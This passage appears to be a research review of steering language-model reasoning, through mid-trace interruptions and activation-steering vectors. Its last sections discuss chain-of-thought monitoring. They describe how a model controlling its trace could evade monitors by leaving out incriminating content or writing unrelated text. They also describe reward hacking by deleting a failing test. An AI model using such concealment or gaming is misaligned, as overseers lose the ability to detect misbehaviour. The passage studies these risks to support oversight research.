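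Evaluations of text inserted to help a model reason should count the right answers it spoils as well as the wrong answers it fixes. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) tests this by cutting off one model's trace, adding a message from a teacher model and letting the first model continue. Each intervention scores +1 if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 for the reverse and 0 otherwise. Average accuracy after an intervention would not distinguish a teacher that rarely changes anything from one that fixes and breaks answers equally often.

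### Telling the model to hurry

Wu and colleagues studied what happens when a user interrupts a model while it is reasoning. For each mathematics or programming problem, they recorded a full reasoning trace, cut it at a point between 10% and 90% of its length, inserted a message and let the model continue. Some messages ended the reasoning immediately, which could make the answer up to ten times longer. Koh and colleagues found a similar effect with early stopping.

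A milder message only asked for a faster answer. Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b generally shortened their reasoning, while Magistral-Small-1.2 changed little. When the request came 90% of the way through, responses were sometimes longer than they would have been without it, because the models used tokens to discuss the request.

Accuracy stayed about the same on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on hard ones. Wu and colleagues call the main cause "panic", which they define as ending the reasoning after using less than 1% of the remaining token allowance. They attribute most of the new errors to panic, but give the share as up to 80% in one place and above 90% in another.

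One problem asks for a lottery player's chance of winning the grand prize, given that she has won some prize. Of the 115 winning draws, one wins the grand prize, so the chance is 1/115 and the requested sum of numerator and denominator is 116. A gpt-oss model had already found the 115 when the message arrived. It ended its trace almost immediately and repeated the calculation in its answer. It got 115 again, but wrote the fraction as 1/105 and answered 106.

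Asking for terse reasoning from the start doesn't solve this. With Chain of Draft, a prompting method that keeps each step very short, Qwen3-8B panicked on 13.1% of AIME problems when the message came 30% of the way through, compared with 3.8% with ordinary reasoning. Choosing a lower effort level before the task starts is probably safer than asking the model to speed up during it.

### Giving the model new information

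Wu and colleagues also tested corrections to the problem itself. They altered each problem and later inserted an update that restored the original. One altered problem describes a triangle with two sides of 10 and asks for the smallest perimeter if the third side is a prime number. The answer is 10 + 10 + 2 = 22. The update changes the two equal sides to 8, allows any whole number for the third side and asks for the largest perimeter, which is 8 + 8 + 15 = 31. A model that ignores the update answers 22, so the final answer shows whether the model used it.

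Without further help, the models often failed to use the update, and accuracy fell by up to 60% when it came late. In many failures, the model noticed the update but questioned whether it was genuine or went back to the original problem, even though the system prompt had told it to expect updates. Wu and colleagues call this "self-doubt" and, based on GPT-5's classification of the failed traces, link it to about 80% of the errors when the update came at the 30% point. The gpt-oss models showed very little self-doubt.

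After the update, the program added a few sentences in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user and that it needed to revise its reasoning. This removed the performance loss on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced it on AIME and programming problems, where Qwen3 remained unreliable. A paraphrase of these sentences worked about equally well. Much smaller models may not benefit, since Qwen3-1.7B handled updates poorly even on grade-school problems.

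The inserted sentence describes a check that the model never made. That does no harm in an experiment where every update is correct. In a product, it would also make the model more likely to accept a false or malicious update, so the software would have to confirm the update's source before inserting the sentence.

The update can go into the trace or into a new user message. With the added sentences, inserting it into the trace worked slightly better, partly because some models can't properly resume reasoning after a new message. Continuing also usually took fewer tokens than starting again. On programming problems, gpt-oss never needed more than 110% of the tokens of an uninterrupted run, while abandoning a trace at 90% and restarting would take about 190%.

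In agents, later updates sometimes do less harm. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupts agents on websites after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the actions they would otherwise take. Larger models did better when interrupted later, while smaller ones did worse. These agents may also have to undo earlier actions, such as filling in a form, and correcting the trace alone can't do that.

Some commercial products now let users redirect a model during a response. OpenAI says that GPT-5.4 Thinking can show a plan in ChatGPT before it does the work, so that the user can "adjust course mid-response". According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just got another brain boost with GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a user can correct a plan that doesn't fit the request before the final answer arrives. Showing the plan first makes sense given that Wu and colleagues' models handled late updates poorly. The user can judge the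 correction's effect by the final answer, but can't inspect the raw trace to see how the model used it.

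## Steering the reasoning through internal activations

Activation steering changes a model's internal activations, whereas prefilling and inserted sentences change the text it continues. Researchers have used steering to make models backtrack more or less often, express more or less doubt, and produce longer or shorter reasoning. It usually moves the reasoning in the intended direction, but it doesn't set an exact length, and large changes reduce accuracy.

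### From labelled passages to a steering vector

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each of which outputs 4,096 numbers per token. If the average activations during backtracking differ from the average in the rest of the trace, the difference is a direction in the space of possible activations. Adding that difference to the model's activations during generation may cause more backtracking.

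Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, tried this on three models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They built each vector in five steps:

1. The models reasoned about 500 tasks in ten categories, such as spatial reasoning and probability.
2. GPT-4o split each trace into passages and labelled them by behaviour. In a riddle about something that has cities but no houses, it labelled a sentence beginning "Wait, perhaps" as backtracking and "That might be a stretch, though" as uncertainty.
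3. For each behaviour and each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over the labelled passages, including the token just before each one, and subtracted the average over the whole dataset.
4. They scaled each vector to the size of an average activation, so that vectors for different behaviours had comparable strength.
5. They chose the layer at which adding the vector would change the model's next-token probabilities most. They skipped early layers where the vectors mostly reflected particular words.

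For backtracking, this gave layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter model. The choice of layer may matter less for other vectors. *The Value Axis* (2026) steers along a direction that represents whether the model is on the right track, and the effects were consistent across the middle-to-late layers.

During generation, a program applies the vector at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the layer's activations for the current token, v is the steering vector, α is the strength, and h′ is what the next layer receives. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it. The model's weights stay the same, so setting α to 0 restores its ordinary behaviour.

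Suppose a layer has only two activations. They average (3, 1) in backtracking passages and (1, 2) overall, so v is (2, −1). If the current token's activations are (1, 1), steering with α = 0.5 changes them to (2, 0.5), and α = −0.5 changes them to (0, 1.5).

A positive α tends to lengthen the reasoning if the vector represents backtracking, but shortens it if the vector points towards quick or confident reasoning.

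### Backtracking, uncertainty and testing examples

Venhoff and colleagues tested their vectors on 50 new tasks. Adding a vector made the model backtrack, express uncertainty and test examples more often, and subtracting it reduced these behaviours. They report the sizes of these effects only in a chart, as changes in the share of tokens that show each behaviour, so the paper is better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their exact size.

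Steering also changed how much the model drew on recalled facts. In one task, the 14-billion-parameter model had to find the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. Without steering, it recalled that a deck has 52 cards and 13 hearts. With the steering vector added, it also listed the four suits and explained why combinations matter when cards aren't replaced.

The test didn't measure whether the answers were right, and it cut responses off at 1,000 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. GPT-4o also made some labelling mistakes. The vectors for uncertainty and backtracking point in moderately similar directions, probably because models often express doubt before they change approach, so steering one behaviour may also affect the other.

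### A direction that exists before reasoning training

A vector might work because reasoning training created the behaviour it controls, or because training used something the model already had. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it. They ran the same reasoning traces through both, computed a backtracking vector from each, and added each vector to both models.

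| Source of the vector | Added to the base model | Added to the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| Reasoning model | No backtracking | More backtracking |

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents some concept that training later connects to backtracking.

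The vector doesn't seem to work just by making the word "wait" more probable. When the researchers convert the base model's vector directly into token scores, it doesn't significantly raise the probability of "wait" or "but". The vector also works best when they take it from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. This suggests it captures something that leads to backtracking, not just the words that express it. Adding random noise also produced some extra "Wait"s, but far fewer than the vector did.

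Ward and colleagues studied one model and call the result an existence proof. The direction is active in much of the model's ordinary text, including many places where no backtracking follows, so it is probably one of several signals behind the behaviour. DeepSeek trained this model to imitate R1's traces, so the experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning would reuse the base model's representations in the same way.

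### Confidence and backtracking

Much of the length of a trace comes after the model has first stated an answer. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. They looked for "answer proposals", sentences in which the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. About 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer, but the models proposed an answer an average of about eight times per trace.

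The table shows how often a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" came directly after a proposal, in percent.

| Model | After mid-trace proposals | After final proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 60.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.2 | 0.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.8 | 1.9 |

Part of this gap follows from the definition, because a proposal isn't final if the model backtracks and then proposes an answer again. But the gap still makes the next word a convenient test of whether steering pushes the model towards stopping.

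Cheng and colleagues computed a confidence vector and a commitment vector. For the confidence vector, they followed each proposal with an unfinished sentence prompting the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings. For the commitment vector, they subtracted the average activations at mid-trace proposals from those at final ones. Around the layers where the confidence vector worked best, the two vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.028.

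Both vectors nevertheless changed the probability that a backtracking word would follow a proposal. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Confidence added | Confidence subtracted | Commitment added | Commitment subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | −22 | +36 | −30 | +26 |
| Qwen3-32B | −22 | +42 | −24 | +40 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −34 | +40 | −38 | +43 |

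The model's stated confidence also differed by 4.3 to 6.1 points on the ten-point scale between adding and subtracting the confidence vector, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 points for the commitment vector. This suggests that the two vectors affect backtracking differently. The commitment vector seems to act close to the point where the model chooses its words. In Olmo, it directly favours the first token of the marker that ends the trace. Olmo's confidence vector favours words such as "flawless" when added and words such as "questionable" when subtracted.

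High ratings tend to come later in a trace, so the researchers tested whether the confidence vector reflected only position. When they matched the positions of the high and low ratings, the vector kept about 89% of its effect on backtracking.

On one competition problem, Olmo reached the correct answer, 107, but then generated text questioning it because an olympiad problem might have a smaller answer. With the confidence vector added, it repeated 107 and ended its reasoning. Subtracting the vector had the opposite effect on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. After correctly calculating that a lunch cost $155, the model went back to the question and started checking again.

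In full continuations from a proposal partway through the reasoning trace, adding the confidence vector shortened the rest of the response by an average of 1,323 tokens, and subtracting it lengthened the rest by 2,511. Accuracy changed little. In ordinary use, the positions of proposals aren't known in advance, so Cheng and colleagues also steered weakly from the first token or from token 5,000 onwards.

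| Model | Length, from the start | Accuracy, from the start | Length, after 5,000 tokens | Accuracy, after 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | −15.2% | −2.3 points | −7.1% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | −8.4% | −0.4 points | −3.0% | +0.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −20.0% | −1.2 points | −10.4% | −0.7 points |

The losses were larger on some hard problems. Olmo's score on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8% with steering from the start, but only to 79.2% with the delay. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early steering makes the model overconfident at steps where backtracking would help. But the delay doesn't reliably help. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's AIME score fell from 63.3% to 60.8% with early steering and to 58.3% with the delay. On a test of 30 problems, differences of this size could be due to chance.

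Inserting text can affect when a model stops more than steering its activations does. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, adding a confident sentence after a proposal raised the share of traces that ended within 128 tokens by 44 percentage points, while steering at that point raised it by 26. Steering was more reliable than inserted text for making a model reopen reasoning it was about to finish.

### Faster and slower reasoning

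A vector can also target the general style of the reasoning. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) began by observing that a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model tended to start its shortest responses to MATH-500 problems with "To" or "First", and its longest with "Okay" or "Alright". Starting the trace with "To" cut response length by a factor of 5.4 on average, but reduced accuracy to 60% of its original level.

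They used this trick to produce a fast and a slow solution to each of several thousand mathematics problems and kept the pairs in which both were correct. They took only the opening steps of each solution, cut to similar lengths, so that the vector wouldn't pick up signals for ending the trace. Principal component analysis then found the main direction separating the fast openings from the slow ones. The program adds this vector, scaled by α, at every token in up to 20 of the later layers. A positive α gives terser steps, and a negative α gives more careful ones, with more checking and backtracking.

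Lin and colleagues tested four models on mathematics, science and programming. Steering with α = −4 raised average accuracy by 1.5 points. Appending "Wait" three times lowered average accuracy in all four models and usually used more tokens. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, this added about 8,000 tokens per response and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, while steering added about 2,100 tokens and raised accuracy by 2.0 points.

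When used to shorten reasoning, steering was more accurate than budget forcing at the same average length for each question, by 8.2 points at α = 4 and by 11.4 points at α = 16. Budget forcing was at a disadvantage because it allowed only ten tokens for the answer after cutting off the reasoning, so a model that had not finished its calculation had to guess. A larger allowance might have narrowed the gap.

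Lin and colleagues also varied α within a trace. Their program compares the next-token predictions of earlier layers with the final prediction and treats a large difference as a sign of difficulty. When the difference jumps, the program sets α to −4, then raises it by 2 per token up to +4. Across four mathematics and science tests, this raised accuracy by 1.3 points and cut tokens by 8.6% on average. Switching α at random on the 7-billion-parameter model gave smaller gains or none and lengthened the responses, so the difficulty signal seems to help.

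### Whether fewer backtracking words mean less rechecking

Studies often measure backtracking by counting words such as "wait", but models can use these words without changing approach. Ward and colleagues compared the word count with GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o classed 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking without steering, but only 48% under strong steering towards backtracking, so the count rose partly because the model added "wait" without backtracking. GPT-4o's labels are imperfect too. When the researchers judged the sentences themselves, they classed about 83% of those flagged by the word count as backtracking.

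The word "wait" also has more than one use. *Oops, Wait* (2026) divides each trace at the point where the probability of the answer jumps. Before that point, "wait" usually extends or reconsiders the solution, while after it, the word usually introduces a check or a restatement. Removing the word may therefore prevent a new idea before the jump or a correction after it.

Accuracy can rise when steering sharply reduces a model's use of reflection keywords. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), steering a 1.5-billion-parameter model reduced these keywords from 39.1 to 10.7 per response and raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 60.8% to 78.4%. Prompting the model to reflect less raised accuracy only to 67.2%. But the test cut off responses at 4,096 tokens, and steering shortened the average response from 1,547 words to 1,008. Much of the gain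 may have come from finishing within the limit, so the result isn't good evidence that the removed checks were useless.

Cheng and colleagues provide a more direct test. They took wrong proposals on questions the model had answered correctly at another point or in another attempt, and right proposals on questions it had elsewhere answered wrongly. They then let the model continue from each proposal with and without steering. The table shows their counts summed over the three models, where steering means adding the confidence vector.

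| Outcome | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposal corrected | 121 of 744 (16%) | 97 of 744 (13%) |
| Right proposal lost | 58 of 652 (9%) | 45 of 652 (7%) |

Steering therefore seems to have reduced some real rechecking, which can correct wrong answers but also introduce mistakes. As with forced extensions, the net effect on accuracy depends on how many answers are already right.

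*VERS* (2026), which edits activations at selected points in the trace, also found that reasoning after the model settles on an answer often still corrects that answer. The method shortens this later reasoning instead of stopping it, but the result was too imprecise to show that accuracy stays the same. The unsteered model scored 91.4% in one run and 90.2% in another on the same 400 questions, so a difference of about a point is weak evidence that steering preserves accuracy.

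### What strong steering does to accuracy

The same α can have little effect on one model and badly damage another. The table shows the change in accuracy that Lin and colleagues found, averaged over four benchmarks, with the change in average response length in brackets.

| Model | α = −4 | α = 4 | α = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +1.7 (+21%) | −1.1 (−15%) | −11.2 (−60%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +2.0 (+32%) | −3.3 (−26%) | −24.9 (−82%) |
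| QwQ-32B | +1.1 (+10%) | −0.2 (−11%) | −3.4 (−24%) |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.2 (+8%) | −1.4 (−6%) | −3.1 (−19%) |

The change in response length predicts the loss in performance better than α does. At α = 16, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 24.9 points and QwQ-32B lost 3.4, mostly because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B shortened its responses more. At α = 4, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B shortened its responses by 26% and lost 3.3 points, about the same as QwQ lost for a 24% cut.

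Values of α are even harder to compare between papers. Cheng and colleagues measure α in units of the average activation size at the chosen layer, so α = 1 is already a strong intervention. Some of their larger values produced broken text that ran to the token limit without reaching an answer.

Strong steering towards longer reasoning can produce more tokens without more useful reasoning. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steers towards or away from the activations associated with ending the reasoning. Accuracy changed by only about 1% for strengths up to 0.4, and length changed fairly smoothly up to 0.8. Beyond 0.8, the model increasingly fell into loops, and the extra tokens no longer came from meaningful computation. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) leaves failed traces out of its length measurements and reports the failure rate separately, because steering towards verbose reasoning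 can cause more failures and the failed traces can be unusually long. Including them would make the steering look more effective than it is.

Steering with a vector built to separate correct from incorrect reasoning doesn't reliably make a model more accurate. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), stronger steering often changed more outcomes, but it improved some and worsened others, and no strength was consistently beneficial.

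### Other tasks, other models and closed models

Vectors transfer fairly well between tasks within one model. Cheng and colleagues computed a confidence vector from each of five datasets, and within each model the five vectors had cosine similarities of at least 0.85. Lin and colleagues built their vectors only from mathematics problems, but using them to slow the R1-Distill models also raised the models' scores in science and programming.

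Steering's effect on accuracy is less consistent across domains. At α = 4, Qwen3-8B's accuracy changed by no more than about a percentage point on mathematics and science but fell from 66.5% to 61.8% on programming. A developer who chooses α using mathematics problems could therefore miss a substantial loss of accuracy on code.

Moving a vector to another model is harder. Models of different sizes usually have activation lists of different lengths, which makes the addition impossible, so researchers normally compute a new vector for each model. *Reliable Control-Point Selection* reports an exception for models that share an architecture and had similar training data. A vector from one 1.5-billion-parameter model raised the accuracy of another, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B, by 15.4 points to 81.6%. The method itself has worked on models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on self-contained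 questions. These results don't show how it would affect much larger models or agents that work through many steps.

Customers of closed models have no access to activations, so only the provider could apply a steering vector, perhaps letting customers set α. Lin and colleagues' method runs in vLLM, a widely used serving program, and Cheng and colleagues found that steering had a negligible effect on speed. The provider would need to calibrate the α setting separately for each model.

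## Whether more controllable reasoning is desirable

Researchers disagree about whether models should get better at following instructions about their reasoning traces. Some want this so that users can shape and check the reasoning. Others read traces to catch misbehaviour and are relieved that models have so little control over them, because a model that can rewrite its trace on request might also be able to leave out the evidence they are looking for.

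### The case for traces that follow instructions

Kwon and colleagues argue that a trace in the requested language or format is more predictable and easier to pass to other software. It should also be easier to audit. For example, if a user asks for JSON steps with a citation for each piece of evidence, a program can check that every step includes a citation. They also expect controllable reasoning to be harder for a malicious prompt to derail and to reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

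Their experiments measure compliance and don't test any of these benefits. The claims about language and format hardly need testing, since someone who reads only Spanish will get more out of a Spanish trace.

The claim about reward hacking is weaker. If a coding agent makes its tests pass by deleting the one that fails, a format check would accept any trace in valid JSON, whether or not it mentions the deletion. Catching the shortcut depends on whether the trace mentions it, which is what worries the other side.

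### Why low control reassures people who monitor traces

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that when models reason in human language, developers have an unusual opportunity to check that reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. In practice, another model, called a monitor, often does the checking. The paper's authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

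A monitor that sees only the reasoning trace can flag only what the trace contains. Nishimura-Gasparian writes that a model with strong control over its reasoning might evade such a monitor by leaving out incriminating information or by adding harmless-sounding reasons for suspicious behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls low controllability "a desirable property" because it suggests that a model would also struggle to disguise its reasoning.

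This argument relies on an indirect measurement. It is hard to get a model to show how well it could deliberately hide something, so CoT-Control measures how often models follow harmless instructions about their traces. A low score is reassuring only if the same weakness would also prevent concealment, and if more control makes traces less informative. METR's fine-tuning experiment did not test the second condition. It also suggested that the reassurance may not last, since small changes in ordinary training could accidentally increase control.

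### How monitorability is measured

Van Deventer and colleagues examined the link between control and monitorability in twelve open models. In each of six tests, a separate monitor read the trace and some context about the task, but not the final answer, and predicted something about the model's behaviour.

- Four intervention tests add something that might sway the model, and the monitor looks for its influence in the trace. The additions are a hint about the answer to a science question, an instruction to answer wrongly on purpose, stored information about the user, and a suggestion that favours a wrong moral judgment.
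- One process test uses physics questions with known solution paths, each made up of theorems. The monitor lists the theorems that the model applied. The score is the share of correct responses in which the monitor finds at least one complete path.
- One outcome test asks about a chart but leaves out the image. The monitor predicts whether the model will admit that the image is missing or give a misleading answer.

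For the outcome test, the score is

g-mean = √(sensitivity × specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and doesn't flag 80% of the others scores √0.72, or about 0.85. One that flags everything scores 0. The physics score doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor could list theorems the model never used without losing points.

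Another problem with intervention tests is that a hint the model ignores leaves nothing to detect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies tests from the same collection, addresses this by sampling 30 responses with the intervention and 30 without, then dropping questions where the intervention has no effect. It uses separate responses for choosing the questions and for scoring them, because otherwise the selection would favour questions where the effect looked large by chance.

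### The twelve-model comparison

Van Deventer and colleagues ranked the models by how well they followed each of eight instructions about the trace, and again by their score on each monitorability test. They then calculated how closely the rankings agreed, using a correlation where 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relationship. If more control always came with less monitorability, every correlation would be negative.

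| Monitorability test | Adding markers or changing style (six instructions) | Omitting a word | Avoiding the first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics theorems | 0.29 to 0.74 | −0.55 | −0.37 |
| Hints on science questions | 0.01 to 0.43 | −0.35 | −0.13 |
| Missing chart | Mixed | Weakly negative | Weakly negative |
| Deliberate wrong answers | Mostly weak | Mostly weak | Mostly weak |
| Stored user information | Mostly weak | Mostly weak | Mostly weak |
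| Moral judgments | Positive | Positive | Positive |

The physics results fit a narrower version of the safety argument, in which the ability to leave things out is a warning sign but the ability to add things or change the style isn't. However, the individual models' scores make even this version doubtful. GLM-5.2 followed both omission instructions better than any of the other eleven models, yet it scored 0.94 on physics, the same as DeepSeek-V3.2, which almost never followed either.

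The negative correlation for omitting a word comes largely from five models that scored between 0.00 and 0.03 on that instruction. All five scored between 0.94 and 0.96 on physics, while the other seven scored between 0.87 and 0.94. Four of the five are Qwen or DeepSeek models, so the correlation may partly reflect how two developers train their models.

The physics scores are also too close together to give a reliable ranking. All twelve lie between 0.87 and 0.96, and the standard deviation of a single score is between 0.02 and 0.08. The gap between gpt-oss-120b at the bottom and DeepSeek-R1 at the top is only about one standard deviation of the difference between them. Repeating the test could easily change the order, and a rank correlation depends entirely on the order.

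Twelve models is also a very small sample. Two unrelated rankings of twelve items have a correlation beyond ±0.59 about one time in twenty, and neither −0.55 nor −0.37 passes that threshold. The highest physics correlation, 0.74, does pass it, but eight instructions and six tests give 48 correlations, and two or three of those would be expected to pass by chance.

Some of the other tests are even less informative. On moral judgments, half the models scored 0.00 and none scored above 0.22, so the positive correlations depend on small differences near zero. On deliberate wrong answers, Qwen3-32B's score was 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.42. When the researchers resampled their data for that test, only 29.6% of the samples gave a usable score for all twelve models.

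Van Deventer and colleagues therefore treat the correlations as descriptive. Even a firm correlation wouldn't show that control makes a trace more or less revealing, because something else could affect both. For example, training that makes a model more careful might help it follow a format and lead it to write out more of its steps. The comparison doesn't support a general rule that more control means less monitorability, but it doesn't show that control is safe either.

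### Why following a format says little about concealment

Five of the eight format instructions apply from the first token of the trace, so a low score partly reflects the model's tendency to open with "Okay". A model can conceal a fact without changing its usual opening, by leaving the fact out later. Van Deventer and colleagues warn that current benchmarks may therefore understate how much control models have over the rest of the trace.

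A model can follow an instruction to leave out a word and still express the idea, although such instructions seem closer to concealment. For example, a trace can apply the conservation of momentum in an equation without using the word "momentum", and a monitor looking for theorems would still find it. Conversely, a model could hide the influence of a hint by leaving out one sentence, without avoiding any particular word.

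A compliance test also shows only what a model does when asked. Nishimura-Gasparian points out that a model might have its own motive to control its reasoning trace, and that prompt instructions might not bring out the same ability.

Format tests may still have some predictive value. Van Deventer and colleagues cite Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026), who found that control scores predicted how models' traces would become less revealing after training on documents about monitoring. Scores for changing the case of letters did not predict this, but scores for several other instructions did, including adding a marker before each sentence. The marker result conflicts with the physics test, where models better at adding markers tended to have more informative traces.

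A better test would directly measure whether a model can withhold or misrepresent information that a monitor needs. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more control over their traces can reveal less to a monitor, even if nobody has trained them to evade one.

### OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra

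OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its trace better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its trace monitors under adversarial conditions, but adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to avoid detection. It also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions in its alignment evaluations.

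*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the release, objects that some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from reading Astra's traces. If the traces have become less revealing, that evidence is weaker. The objection doesn't apply to evidence from Astra's actions.

Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of CoT-Control traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The UK AI Security Institute also found a large increase, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra. The institute didn't test whether Astra evades monitors, and it makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

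Two examples in the system card show why the kind of control matters. In a question about particle decay, Astra was told to alternate capital and small letters in its reasoning. Its trace did so throughout but still contained the formula, the calculation and the chosen option. In a trivia question about an American official, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. Its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it then answered correctly. A monitor could check the physics in the first trace, but the second gave no information about how Astra reached its answer.

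The trivia question probably needed only recall, so the example doesn't show that Astra can hide a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can conceal such reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* disagrees, arguing that a trace can help with a harmful task by holding useful notes that look innocent by themselves.

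OpenAI attributes the drop in Astra's monitorability under ordinary conditions mainly to its tendency to write shorter, less informative traces, rather than to better control. Astra also seems to have less need to write its reasoning out. When its traces are longer, monitorability mostly recovers, although a few tests still show some loss, including one on destructive actions.

The cause of these changes is disputed. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributes the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, and rules out both direct training pressure on the traces and changes in architecture. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* accepts that greater capability explains part of the drop, but considers the drop too large for capability to explain all of it. It also notes that OpenAI's earlier research found that reinforcement learning reduces control, yet control has risen as OpenAI does more of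 that training.

Some of the concern is about Astra's design, which passes data through some layers more than once, allowing more computation between written tokens. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

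### Control of length and control of content

Few people object to controlling the length of a trace. A customer who chooses a lower effort level wants a cheaper or faster answer and isn't asking the model to misrepresent anything.

Length still matters for oversight, because a shorter trace gives a monitor less to read. In the extreme case, the method of Ramji and colleagues produces short traces that no person can read. A company that monitors its agents should therefore test the monitor at the effort levels the agents use. It should also compare control scores only between traces of similar length, because short traces are easier to control.

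The main dispute is over controlling the content of the reasoning. Users who want a certain language or format can often get it in the answer or by converting the finished trace, without training the model to reshape its trace. An auditor would still need the original trace, preferably from a model that had not been trained to reshape it.

For models whose developers rely on monitoring, a more convenient format doesn't seem worth the possible loss of oversight. OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the rise in control in future training runs. It is also studying alternatives that don't rely on the trace, such as monitoring a model's internal activations, but it says there is "real uncertainty" about whether these efforts will work as models become more capable.
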